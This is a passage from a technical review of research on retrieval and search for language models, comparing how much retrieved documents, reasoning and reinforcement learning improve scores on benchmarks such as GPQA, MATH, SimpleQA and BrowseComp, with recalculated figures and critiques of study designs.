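Lyu and colleagues had found a small gain for another reasoning model, QwQ-32B. With CompactDS, its score rose from 58.1% to 63.1% on GPQA Diamond (10 more correct answers) and from 91.0% to 93.2% on MATH-500, a subset of 500 MATH problems (11 more). Wu and colleagues also tested QwQ-32B, and differences in prompts and sampling settings may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies.

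Part of the problem may be that some reasoning models work less well with any extra text in their input. Qwen3-32B also did worse when Wu and colleagues gave it worked solutions to other problems or general problem-solving templates.

### A store of methods

Wu and colleagues argue that on hard problems, reasoning models more often lack a method than a fact. Web pages rarely explain how to break up a problem, choose an approach or check a result. They therefore built a collection of short explanations of this kind, which they call Reasoning Memory:

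1. Take a public set of worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and keep one for each of about 3.2 million questions in science, mathematics and coding.
2. Have QwQ-32B split each solution into about ten general subquestions, such as how to convert a number from another base to decimal.
3. Have QwQ-32B write a routine of about 200 words for each subquestion, leaving out the answer and any intermediate results. This produces 32 million pairs of subquestions and routines.
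4. At test time, begin the model's chain of thought with a fixed sentence about searching for a similar, more basic problem. The next sentence that the model writes becomes the query.
5. Use the ReasonIR retriever to find the ten stored subquestions closest to the query.
6. Insert each of the ten routines into a separate group of three attempts, which makes 30 attempts in total.
7. Discard routines that lead to unusually long attempts, keep the eight shortest of the remaining attempts, and average their accuracy.

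The last step would help without any retrieval, because a long chain of thought is often a sign that the model is lost. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the method with a baseline that also made 30 attempts and kept the eight shortest, but had no routines. Averaged over the three models and six sets of problems, the scores were (calculated):

| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No retrieval, no selection | 50.0% |
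| Shortest 8 of 30 attempts, no routines | 54.9% |
| Shortest 8 of 30 attempts, with routines | 59.8% |

The headline gains of 19.5% over no retrieval and 8.9% over the matched baseline are relative. In percentage points they are 9.8 and 4.9, so half of the improvement over no retrieval came from making more attempts and preferring short ones.

The other half depended on the routines, and another control suggests that their content mattered for at least one model. OpenThinker3-7B scored 75.8% on the 2024 AIME when it received routines, but 54.7% when it wrote a query and received nothing back. For a DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights, the difference was only 2 points, which is less than one of the test's 30 problems.

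It is less clear that the routines taught the models anything new. One problem was to find every base $b$ above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The DeepSeek model's query was what 17 in base $b$ equals in decimal, and it received the routine for converting between bases. A model that can attempt AIME can almost certainly do this conversion already. The routine may have helped by making the model start with the conversion, which turns the two numbers into $b+7$ and $9b+7$. In another of the paper's successful examples, the model had to find the size of a school where two-thirds of the students, or 834, took music. The retrieved routine explained how to divide decimals, which the solution didn't need.

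Wu and colleagues also tried the routines on an Nvidia model with 8 billion weights, whose training had probably included versions of the same worked solutions. Compared with the matched baseline, its score was 1.6 points higher on AIME, 1.4 points lower on GPQA Diamond and almost the same on LiveCodeBench. Retrieval may have helped little because training had already taught the model the methods, or because training had already given it the habit of using methods it knew. The result therefore fits both the view that retrieval supplies knowledge and the view that it elicits reasoning.

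### Facts and methods written to order

Reasoning Memory differs from CompactDS in length, relevance and format as well as content, so comparing the two can't isolate the value of giving a model a method for solving the problem. Wu and colleagues tried to measure that value separately in an appendix experiment. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, read each test question and wrote two paragraphs, typically of 100 to 200 tokens each. One gave background facts such as definitions, formulas and theorems, and the other described how to approach that type of problem. The models being tested then answered the question with one of the paragraphs in the input. The table gives the average gain in points over no added text on AIME, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench.

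| Model family | Type | Factual paragraph | Procedural paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoning | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Instruction-tuned | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reasoning | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Instruction-tuned | 12.1 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Reasoning (QwQ-32B) | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that methods help consistently more than facts. Procedural paragraphs led to a higher average score than factual ones for every model, and to a higher score in 14 of the 18 separate comparisons. But the average advantage was only 1.6 points, and the factual paragraphs produced more than four-fifths of the gain that the procedural ones did. If the models had lacked only methods, background facts should have helped much less.

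Either paragraph could have given away part of the solution, because GPT-5.2 could probably solve many of these problems and choosing the one relevant theorem is often most of the difficulty. Wu and colleagues told it to leave calculations, specific numbers and intermediate results out of the procedural paragraph, and to leave steps towards a solution and any explanation of how the facts related to the question out of the factual one. They write that the text must not reveal the final answer, but the printed instructions for the factual paragraph don't directly forbid stating it. Wu and colleagues also don't describe any check of the finished paragraphs.

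This matters most on GPQA Diamond, where a single definition can rule out several options. The instruction-tuned models gained 16 to 25 points on that test, compared with 1 to 7 points on AIME. Llama 3.1 8B gained 22 points from the factual paragraphs, but only 2.5 from CompactDS on the full GPQA. Some of that difference must come from the paragraphs being more relevant, and some may come from leaked answers.

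The experiment therefore estimates how much an expert's hint helps. Ying and colleagues found something similar when people wrote the hints. A list of the necessary concepts raised scores far more than the papers the concepts came from did.

### When the model decides whether to search

In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026) let Llama 3.1 8B pause its reasoning any number of times to write a query and read the results. They compared this with a plain chain of thought and with a single search before the model began, using GSM8K (a set of school word problems) and MATH-500.

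| Test | Plain chain of thought | One search at the start | Search when the model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.1% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| MATH-500 | 44.2% | 42.4% | 50.6% |

The single search lowered both scores, while optional search raised both. But on MATH-500, the model did best on the problems where it didn't search. Shakya and colleagues report that it got 63.7% of those right, compared with 44.2% for plain chain of thought. They interpret the decision not to search as a sign that the model can assess its own knowledge.

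The two percentages cover different problems. The 44.2% is for all 500, while the 63.7% is only for the 306 on which the model didn't search, and these were easier. It searched on 14% of problems at the lowest of five difficulty levels and on 60% at the highest. The full counts allow a comparison on the same problems:

| MATH-500 problems | Plain chain of thought | Optional search |
|---|---|---|
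| Model searched (194) | 57 right (29.4%) | 57 right (29.4%) |
| Model didn't search (306) | 164 right (53.6%) | 195 right (63.7%) |

The plain chain of thought also did better on those 306 problems, which removes nearly half of the 19.5-point gap. The remaining 10.1 points can't come from documents, since neither method read any. One possible cause is the optional-search instructions, which included the option to look up a formula, a definition or similar problems. Even a small change of wording can alter how a model reasons.

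On the 194 problems where the model did search, the two methods tied. Optional search corrected 25 answers and got 25 others wrong that had been right without it. Because of a second selection problem, this tie could occur even if the documents helped. If the model searches mainly when an attempt is going badly, the attempts with a search are mostly bad ones, while the plain attempts at the same problems are a mixture of good and bad. A fairer test would let the model write its query, then return documents in a random half of cases and nothing in the rest.

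One of the rescued answers shows how hard it is to separate supply from elicitation here. The model had to factor $x^8+3x^4-4$ completely, and with plain chain of thought it had wrongly assumed that $x^4+4$ couldn't be factored. With search available, it wrote the query "factor x^4 + 4 over integers (Sophie Germain)", and the results gave the two factors. Sophie Germain's identity is the right tool, so the model had already recalled its name and what it was for, and the page supplied at most the formula.

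### Near-copies of the test questions

Retrieval may raise scores by supplying facts or methods that the model lacks. It may also raise them because the searched documents contain the test questions, or close variants of them with solutions. Published tests spread widely, and agents with live web access sometimes find the official answers.

Lyu and colleagues removed any paragraph whose 13-word sequences overlapped with those of a test question by more than 70%. They calculated the overlap by dividing the number of sequences the two shared by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined.

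This filter misses many pages that copy a question. A 60-word question contains 48 such sequences. If a page copies the question but changes one word near the middle, 13 of the sequences change. The page and the question then share 35 of 61 distinct sequences, or 57%, so the page stays in the collection. A 100-word paragraph that quotes the question exactly and adds a 40-word solution also stays, because the overlap is 55%.

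For a comparison with Google, Lyu and colleagues used a much stricter filter, which removed any paragraph that shared even one 13-word sequence with the question. Google's results raised Llama's MMLU Pro score by 6.6 points before filtering and by 3.0 points after. On MMLU, the gain fell from 4.2 points to 1.6. More than half of each gain thus depended on paragraphs that overlapped with the questions, although some of these may have shared only a stock phrase.

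The paper doesn't report CompactDS results under the stricter filter, so its comparison favours CompactDS over Google. This doesn't explain CompactDS's whole lead on MMLU Pro, because even unfiltered Google results gave a score of only 46.4%, against 53.1% for CompactDS.

The passages that Lyu and colleagues print include some very close relatives of the test questions. One GPQA question gives the temperature of the star Sirius as about 10,000 K and asks for the ratio of hydrogen atoms in the second excited state to those in the ground state. CompactDS returned a forum thread about a star at 8,000 K and the first excited state. The thread ends with the formula

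$$\frac{P(E_1)}{P(E_0)} = e^{-(E_1-E_0)/kT}.$$

The model still has to put in the new temperature and an energy gap of 12.1 electronvolts instead of 10.2, which gives about $8.1 \times 10^{-7}$, the option that Lyu and colleagues mark as correct. The full calculation also multiplies by nine, because the higher level has nine times as many states, and this gives a different option on the list. The thread shows how to solve almost the same problem, so it supplies much more than background, although it doesn't give the answer.

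Such worked examples probably explain much of the gain on MATH, because the problems need few unusual facts and the mathematics pages helped far more than any other source. Exact copies don't seem to be the cause. Lyu and colleagues tested eight of the sources separately, and MATH scores rose after their own filter removed the overlapping paragraphs. On MMLU and MMLU Pro, missing facts are a more natural explanation, because many questions depend on specialist knowledge and textbooks helped the most.

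Near-copies are a less convincing explanation for Reasoning Memory's gains. Nvidia had removed known test questions from the source data, and the routines leave out answers. Wu and colleagues also found that routines from programming solutions alone improved AIME scores more than a similar number from mathematics solutions, and programming solutions are unlikely to contain AIME problems. The useful content may be general habits, such as splitting a problem into cases and checking the result, that a model could already have but not use.

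### Whether stronger models gain less

If retrieval only filled gaps in a model's knowledge, stronger models should gain less from it. In Lyu and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 8B gained an average of 6.8 points across all the tests, and the 70B model gained 2.4. But a model that already scores 72% has less room to improve than one that scores 47%. The last two columns below therefore give the calculated net share of each model's wrong answers that retrieval corrected.

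| Model | MMLU Pro, without / with | MATH, without / with | Errors corrected, MMLU Pro | Errors corrected, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.6% / 42.8% | 13.4% / 16.3% | 15% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8% / 53.1% | 46.9% / 55.9% | 22% | 17% |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.4% / 60.6% | 56.3% / 60.3% | 22% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.8% / 65.4% | 72.3% / 77.0% | 18% | 17% |

By this measure, the larger Llama benefited about as much as the smaller one. The weakest model benefited least, especially on MATH, probably because it couldn't follow the examples it received. On GPQA, however, the 70-billion-parameter model's score fell by about 4 points with retrieval, perhaps because loosely relevant passages disrupted reasoning that would otherwise have succeeded.

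In Reasoning Memory, the gains don't decline steadily as models get stronger either. Over the matched baseline, the routines added 2.7 points for the DeepSeek model, which averaged 41% unaided, 7.4 points for OpenThinker3-7B, which averaged 45%, and 4.5 points for Qwen3-32B, which averaged 63%. The Nvidia model that had probably trained on the same solutions showed no consistent gain, although it was no stronger than Qwen3-32B on AIME, GPQA Diamond or LiveCodeBench.

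So a model's general strength is a poor guide to how much it will gain from search. The gain depends on whether the collection contains something the model lacks or fails to use, and whether the model can apply it. A stronger model probably needs more specific documents, since general background is what it is most likely to know already.

All the models tested in these experiments were small or mid-sized, mostly with 7 to 70 billion weights, so the results provide little direct evidence about frontier models. Even within this range, QwQ-32B gained less than 3 points on average from paragraphs that GPT-5.2 had written for the exact questions it was answering.

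## Getting models to recall facts without a search engine

A search result can correct a model's wrong answer even when the model's weights already held what it needed. This is the case if the same model can reach the answer by thinking for longer, with no document in its input. Methods that improve these closed-book answers therefore show how much of what retrieval seems to supply the model could have recalled on its own. This inference fails when the model guesses correctly by luck or when extra training teaches it the facts in the test.

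### Two known facts and no answer

In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Press and colleagues found that models often answered two simple questions correctly but failed a question that combined them. The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong, counting only those whose parts it can answer. If a model can name the architects of 50 libraries and say where each grew up, but answers only 30 of the combined questions, its gap is 40%.

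Press and colleagues found that the gap didn't shrink in larger models, according to *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). That study's own experiments, on models with up to 70 billion weights, suggest this is because larger models were better at the first step, identifying the linking entity, but not clearly better at the second. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises other work showing that models often identified the linking entity correctly but didn't use it in their later layers. The order of the layers may explain this. If a model identifies "Lena Orsatti" only in a late layer, it has already passed the layers that could look up her childhood, unless it writes her name down first.

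In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts until the models recalled each one perfectly. The models combined the facts well when they used a chain of thought, but did no better than chance without one. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found the same failure to combine facts in models that answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly. Training on text that combined facts helped the models answer new questions about the people in that text, but never questions about anyone else.

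Models fail less completely with real facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), the best models combined two known facts without writing out their reasoning more than 80% of the time when the linking entity was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. The type of entity mattered much less when the models used a chain of thought.

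Press and colleagues' remedy, self-ask, has the model write follow-up questions and answer them one at a time. Software can also send each follow-up question to a search engine. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, report how three small models did with similar methods on Bamboogle, Press and colleagues' set of two-step questions:

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | One search | Repeated searches |
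|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.0% | 21.6% | 11.2% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.4% | 24.0% | 16.8% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.8% | 12.8% | 15.2% | 22.4% |

For the first two models, reasoning from memory helped more than a single search. It also achieved nearly 60% of the total gain from repeated searches, so comparing only the first and last columns would overstate how much search helped. The third model scored four points lower with reasoning, a difference of only five questions.

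### Reasoning on and off

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't reliably state without it, even though a question about a single fact has no parts to work through.

Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models were only a few percentage points less likely to have stored obscure facts from Wikipedia than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. When a page corrects a frontier model's answer about an obscure subject, it may therefore be helping the model recall a fact it has already stored. Recall also failed when the researchers reversed questions, for instance by asking which band played its first gig at a certain club instead of where Oasis played its first gig. Models often couldn't produce the answer to the reversed question, but they could pick it from a list as easily as they could for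 the original question.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how this works in *Thinking to Recall*. They used three models whose reasoning users can switch on or off (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B), so the weights were the same in both conditions. They asked the models 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and calculated pass@k, the share of questions a model gets right at least once in $k$ attempts.

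Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both tests, nearly doubling it in some cases, and the gap between answering with and without reasoning often widened with more attempts. Reasoning therefore seems to have brought out answers that the models almost never gave without it. If it had only made already likely answers more likely, repeated sampling without reasoning should have caught up.

A model given many attempts can also get an answer right by luck. If it picks at random from 200 equally likely answers, it has a 0.5% chance of being right on a single attempt, but a 39% chance of being right at least once in 100. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem on EntityQuestions by choosing kinds of fact with many possible answers.

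They summarise the benefit of reasoning in one number. If $a_k$ is pass@k with reasoning and $b_k$ is pass@k without it, the number is

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{5050} \sum_{k=1}^{100} k \left(\frac{a_k}{b_k} - 1\right).$$

This measure is a weighted average of the relative gains, with about three-quarters of the weight on values of $k$ above 50. It was highest for Qwen3-32B, the weakest model, and fell as models became more capable. Gekhman and colleagues attribute the fall to stronger models already recalling more of what they have stored without reasoning. But part of the fall is arithmetic, because a rise from 10% to 20% counts as a gain of 100%, while a rise from 50% to 60% counts as only 20%.

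The gains didn't seem to come from breaking questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA questions needed only one step, and the more complex ones didn't benefit noticeably more.

### Extra computation and related facts

Gekhman and colleagues identified two ways reasoning helps recall. One is by providing extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler raised the model's single-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase once helped less, so the length mattered. On SimpleQA, the benefit grew with length up to about 2,000 tokens, then shrank.

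The other is factual priming, in which the model recalls related facts that lead it to the answer. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini gave a wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got the right one. To test whether the recalled facts help on their own, Gekhman and colleagues extracted them from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the pass@k gain, and filler of similar length did considerably worse.

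The resulting prompt looks like a RAG prompt. If a search engine had returned the list of the first nine kings, the correct answer would have looked like a success for retrieval, although the model could have produced the list itself.

Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the gain to factual priming, but this may not hold for a single attempt. In their tests, single-attempt accuracy with normal reasoning was 27.9% on SimpleQA and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If those figures are comparable with the filler results, filler alone produced roughly three-quarters or more of the improvement. Related facts probably matter more for answers that appear only after many attempts.

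A model can also prime itself with false facts. On SimpleQA, Gemini's final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every checked fact in its reasoning was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They fitted a line predicting accuracy after false facts from accuracy after correct ones, and took its slope of about 0.85 as evidence that false facts lower accuracy.

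That slope is weaker evidence than it seems, because noise in the accuracy measurements also flattens the line. Some questions may have had as few as ten attempts in a group. If all did, and true accuracy varied evenly from 0% to 100%, noise alone would produce a slope of about 0.83. False facts probably do some harm, but how much is unclear.

Choosing only attempts with correct supporting facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 27.9% to 31.3%. However, a model with web search checked those facts, so the improvement relied on retrieval as well as recall.

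### Training models to recall

Developers train most reasoning models on mathematics and code, where the useful steps differ from those that help recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the factual scores of four reasoning models by 0.8 points on average. The gain is small, but it suggests that the models weren't already reasoning about facts as well as they could.

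Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, with reinforcement learning, which makes attempts that earn a reward more likely. They gave it TriviaQA questions with no documents and rewarded correct answers. The table gives scores before and after training. The lenient score uses another model to extract the answer from the response, so it depends less on exact wording.

| Test | Exact match | Lenient score |
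|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% → 63.6% | 60.1% → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% | 30.7% → 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% → 17.0% | 25.5% → 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

On TriviaQA, nearly two-thirds of the exact-match gain disappears under lenient scoring. The model mostly learned to phrase its answers as the test expects. The remaining gains are real but modest, though the one on SimpleQA could be due to chance. Ma and Hewitt also saw little improvement in the reasoning itself. The trained model often just reached the right answer sooner.

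Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, compared eight pairs of instruction-tuned and reasoning models. In one test, models had to give the meaning of medical codes, such as 57.95, which stands for replacing a urinary catheter. Asked directly, DeepSeek-V3 got 54.1% right, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, got 77.8%. When prompted to work down the hierarchy of codes, from chapter to section to procedure, V3 got 71.7% and R1 got 79.2%. The prompt added no medical information but removed about two-thirds of the gap between the two models.

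DeepSeek-V3's knowledge came from its weights, but it may not have stored each code. The test was multiple-choice, so a model that knows that codes beginning with 57 concern the bladder could pick the catheter option by elimination.

The models in a pair can differ in more than their reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled test. They took PopQA facts that Qwen3-8B had failed to recall in three attempts and checked how often each fact's subject and answer appeared together in a large body of text. They trained the model on facts whose subject and answer never appeared together, then tested it on facts where the two often did. The training and test facts were of different kinds, so training couldn't have taught the model the test answers.

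Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test facts from 0% to 10.1%. Ordinary training on the correct answers raised it to only 0.96%, which suggests that luck on a new attempt explains little of the gain. These percentages are consistent with 21 and 2 correct answers on a test set of 208 facts. A larger Qwen model improved from 0% to 7.05%. Success depended on the model continuing to learn from its own latest attempts, since a version that reused attempts from before training reached only 3.37%.

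So training can help models recall some stored facts, but about nine in ten still could not be recalled. Some of these may never have been stored, since a fact's frequent appearance in text is only indirect evidence that a model learned it.

### Training with a real, simulated or imagined search engine

The same kind of training can teach a model to search. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, used this procedure:

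1. The model reasons about the question and writes a query if it needs information.
2. Software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input.
3. The model continues reasoning, and can search again, until it answers or reaches a limit.
4. The model earns a reward only if its answer exactly matches the reference.
5. Training makes successful attempts more likely, but adjusts only the probabilities of words the model wrote itself.

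The last step keeps training from directly teaching the model to reproduce the retrieved pages. The model learns when to search, what to ask and how to use the results, while the facts still come from the search engine. Jin and colleagues report average relative gains over RAG baselines of 41% for Qwen2.5-7B and 20% for Qwen2.5-3B.

Real searches are expensive during training, so Sun and colleagues replaced the search engine with another language model. Their system, ZeroSearch, trains this simulator to write either useful or unhelpful documents on request. The proportion of unhelpful documents rises, slowly at first, while the other model learns to search. At test time, that model uses Google.

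Sun and colleagues describe the ZeroSearch simulator as drawing on what language models already know, but its prompt also contains the original question and the correct answer. The simulator could therefore write a useful document about a fact it had never learned. ZeroSearch shows that a model can learn to search without a search engine, but it doesn't show that the simulator could replace a search engine as a source of facts.

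Simulated documents worked about as well as real ones for training. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 32.8% on seven tests after training with Google, and 30.5%, 33.5% and 34.5% after training with simulators of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Every version used Google during the tests. Training probably taught the model mainly how to search, since otherwise real pages should have given it an advantage.

*SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed the outside source. In self-search reinforcement learning (SSRL), the model writes a query, writes the search results itself, and then answers from them. It uses only its own knowledge, apart from what it learns about the training questions from the rewards.

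Fan and colleagues report that SSRL beat models trained to use a search engine. With Llama 3.1 8B, SSRL averaged 43.1% on six tests without search, while ZeroSearch averaged 41.5% and Search-R1 averaged 40.4%, both using Google. But SSRL's lead depends on Bamboogle, where the systems seem to have answered different sets of questions. SSRL's scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 125, while the Search-R1 and ZeroSearch scores match whole numbers out of 72. The next table shows each system's average on the other five tests, using its better version (calculated).

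| System | Source of documents in training | Source of documents at test time | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompt | No training | None | 20.5% | 23.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | None | None | 27.6% | 36.9% |
| SSRL | The model itself | The model itself | 34.6% | 40.9% |
| Search-R1 | Search engine | Google | 35.2% | 41.3% |
| ZeroSearch | Another model, given the answer | Google | 37.8% | 41.8% |
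| SSRL with up to three real searches | The model itself | Search engine | 40.9% | 35.2% |

Without Bamboogle, SSRL comes slightly behind both systems. The small gap is still remarkable because SSRL has no access to documents. The format may help the model prime itself with related facts, much as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

Some of the gain could also come from the training questions. Fan and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two of the five tests. The training questions were separate from the test questions, but the same answers can appear in both, and such overlap made earlier models rely far more on memory. This overlap is less likely to explain SSRL's gains on the other three tests.

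Among the trained models, real search raised Llama 3.2 3B's average but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's. Across all six tests, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 30.2% with its own imagined search results to 47.9% with real ones. Llama 3.1 8B had learned to read its own text and may have had trouble with real pages, so its drop doesn't mean that the web had no useful information to add.

Fan and colleagues also sampled many closed-book answers from models before this training. In 1,024 attempts per question, Llama 3.1 8B answered 87.2% of Bamboogle questions correctly at least once, and repeated sampling also found some answers on a much harder web research benchmark. But choosing the most common answer was barely more accurate than a single attempt. A model that can produce the right answer may therefore still need a document to identify it.

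Their largest closed-book gain came from training models on the test questions themselves, rewarding agreement with the model's most common answer instead of the correct one. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 35.2% to 56.1%, but the 8B version rose only from 43.1% to 44.8%. It's hard to see how matching an answer that is usually wrong could add 21 points to the smaller model, so this result needs replication.

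### How much of retrieval's benefit could be recall

Sun and colleagues trained the same models with and without search, so their results allow a rough estimate. The table shows averages over six older question sets, excluding Bamboogle. The last column is the calculated share of the improvement that training achieved without any documents.

| Model | Prompted, no search | Trained, no search | Search-R1 | Share achieved without search |
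|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.3% | 27.1% | 41.0% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.0% | 20.7% | 36.2% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.6% | 26.8% | 36.7% | 48% |

These shares include gains from better phrasing as well as recall, because the scores require an exact match. Ma and Hewitt's results show how much phrasing can matter. If better phrasing accounted for five points of each trained model's gain, the shares would fall to 29%, 4% and 30%. On the other hand, training without search doesn't bring out everything a model has stored. SSRL got more from the Llama models, and matched nearly all of Search-R1's gain over simple prompting on five tests.

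As a rough guess, a quarter to a half of the benefit of search on these older sets could come from helping models recall facts they already know, though the share varies widely between models. The facts come mostly from Wikipedia, which is probably the most favourable case for recall. On some of these tests, search can add little to the strongest models' scores. GPT-5.2 scored 91.5% on TriviaQA from memory in Ma and Hewitt's study, so search could have corrected at most 8.5% of its answers.

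SimpleQA gives a much lower estimate. On that test, search raised the average score of the five models Aboah Boateng and colleagues studied by 57 points, while reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by about 7 points and training raised GPT-OSS-20B's by less than one. The models and question sets differ, but those differences alone don't explain so large a gap. Some of the missing answers may be in the weights, but current methods recover few of them.

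Reasoning can't help a model recall an event that happened after its training ended, or a fact it never learned. The model may be able to guess such a fact or infer it from others it knows, but otherwise the fact has to come from outside. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can teach new facts, but only because the rewards bring in outside information. The weights also have limited capacity, so better recall can't replace search for every fact. Older question sets rarely test these limits, since most of their answers were on Wikipedia long before developers trained the models.

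## What search agents do on web research benchmarks

Unlike the older question sets, newer benchmarks ask for obscure facts that could take a person hours to find on the web. Models can still answer some of these questions without searching, and their memory also influences what they search for. A search agent's score therefore reflects memory as well as what search supplies, even though memory should contribute almost nothing on such obscure questions.

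### BrowseComp and a version with fixed documents

OpenAI researchers published BrowseComp in 2025. Its 1,266 questions cover subjects from entertainment to geography, and each gives clues to one short answer that is hard to find but easy to check. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) discusses a question about a state with 2.1% population growth, a governor who married in a particular year, and a border with a region of a neighbouring country. The state is Idaho, and the answer is its state bird, the mountain bluebird.

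*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that BrowseComp's creators confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research couldn't solve the questions. That check covered only the models of the time, so later models may be able to answer some of them from memory.

Experiments on the live web are hard to interpret, because pages change and nobody has recorded which ones an agent needs. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, therefore built a fixed collection of documents:

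1. Give o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, each question with its answer, and have it find web pages that support every clue.
2. Drop the questions for which o3 returned nothing usable or a page wouldn't download. This left 1,005.
3. Have 14 students check that the pages support every clue, and search for better ones where they don't. After more than 400 hours of work, 830 questions remained.
4. Mark the pages that contain the answer itself, called gold documents.
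5. Have GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, run these through Google, and add the results as distractors.

The finished collection has 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of them gold, and about 76 distractors. Because the evidence is labelled, an experimenter can check whether an agent retrieved it, give it to the agent directly, or remove it from the collection.

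### The same questions with the evidence supplied

GPT-4.1 answered 14.58% of the questions correctly when it searched the collection with a keyword retriever, and 35.42% with one that compared vectors. When Chen and colleagues gave it all the labelled evidence, it answered 93.49% correctly. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, answered 10.36% correctly with the vector retriever and 83.25% with the evidence. It failed on 50 questions because the evidence was too long for its input.

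*Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. It also used GPT-5.4 to translate the evidence, so that each question's documents were in one of 12 languages, including the original English. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Search | Evidence supplied | Search, translated evidence | Translated evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
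| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.9 | 90.4 | 11.9 | 77.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1 | 94.7 | 15.2 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.6 | 93.9 | 18.0 | 89.2 |

These models can read the evidence well, even in another language, but they often fail to find it. However, the oracle test does more than supply missing facts. The supplied documents mostly concern the right person or place, so the model no longer has to work out which of thousands of candidates fits the clues. The gold documents also contain the answer. Chen and colleagues also kept only questions for which o3 and the students could assemble complete evidence, which favours a high score.

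Part of the gap comes from how well the models search the same collection. Qwen3-32B made fewer than one search per question on average, although it was instructed to use the search tool. GPT-5 made about 22 with the same retriever and answered 70.12% of questions correctly. When Chen and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to high, its searches rose from about 2 to 18 per question and its accuracy from 24.94% to 42.89%. The search tool also limited results by returning only the opening of each document, and GPT-4.1 gained 8 points when it could open documents in full.

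### Answers the models already had

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether search agents discover answers or only check what they already know. It first tested six recent models closed-book on BrowseComp and three other benchmarks, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right (pass@4). BrowseComp scores ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5.

With search tools, those two models reached 69.8% and 73.0% (calculated from the published gains). So at least 71% of the questions DeepSeek solved with tools, and at least 39% of those MiniMax solved, were ones the same model had failed in all four closed-book attempts. Search clearly supplied something on those questions, but a large minority of DeepSeek's successes, and possibly most of MiniMax's, could have come from memory.

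Pass@4 overstates how reliably a model can answer from memory, because one lucky guess in four attempts counts as a success. MiniMax's average closed-book accuracy per attempt could be anywhere from 11.1%, if it answered each solved question correctly only once in four attempts, to 44.5%, if it answered the same questions correctly every time. With tools, it averaged 60.4% per attempt. Search therefore added between 16 and 49 points to average accuracy per attempt, compared with 28.5 points to pass@4.

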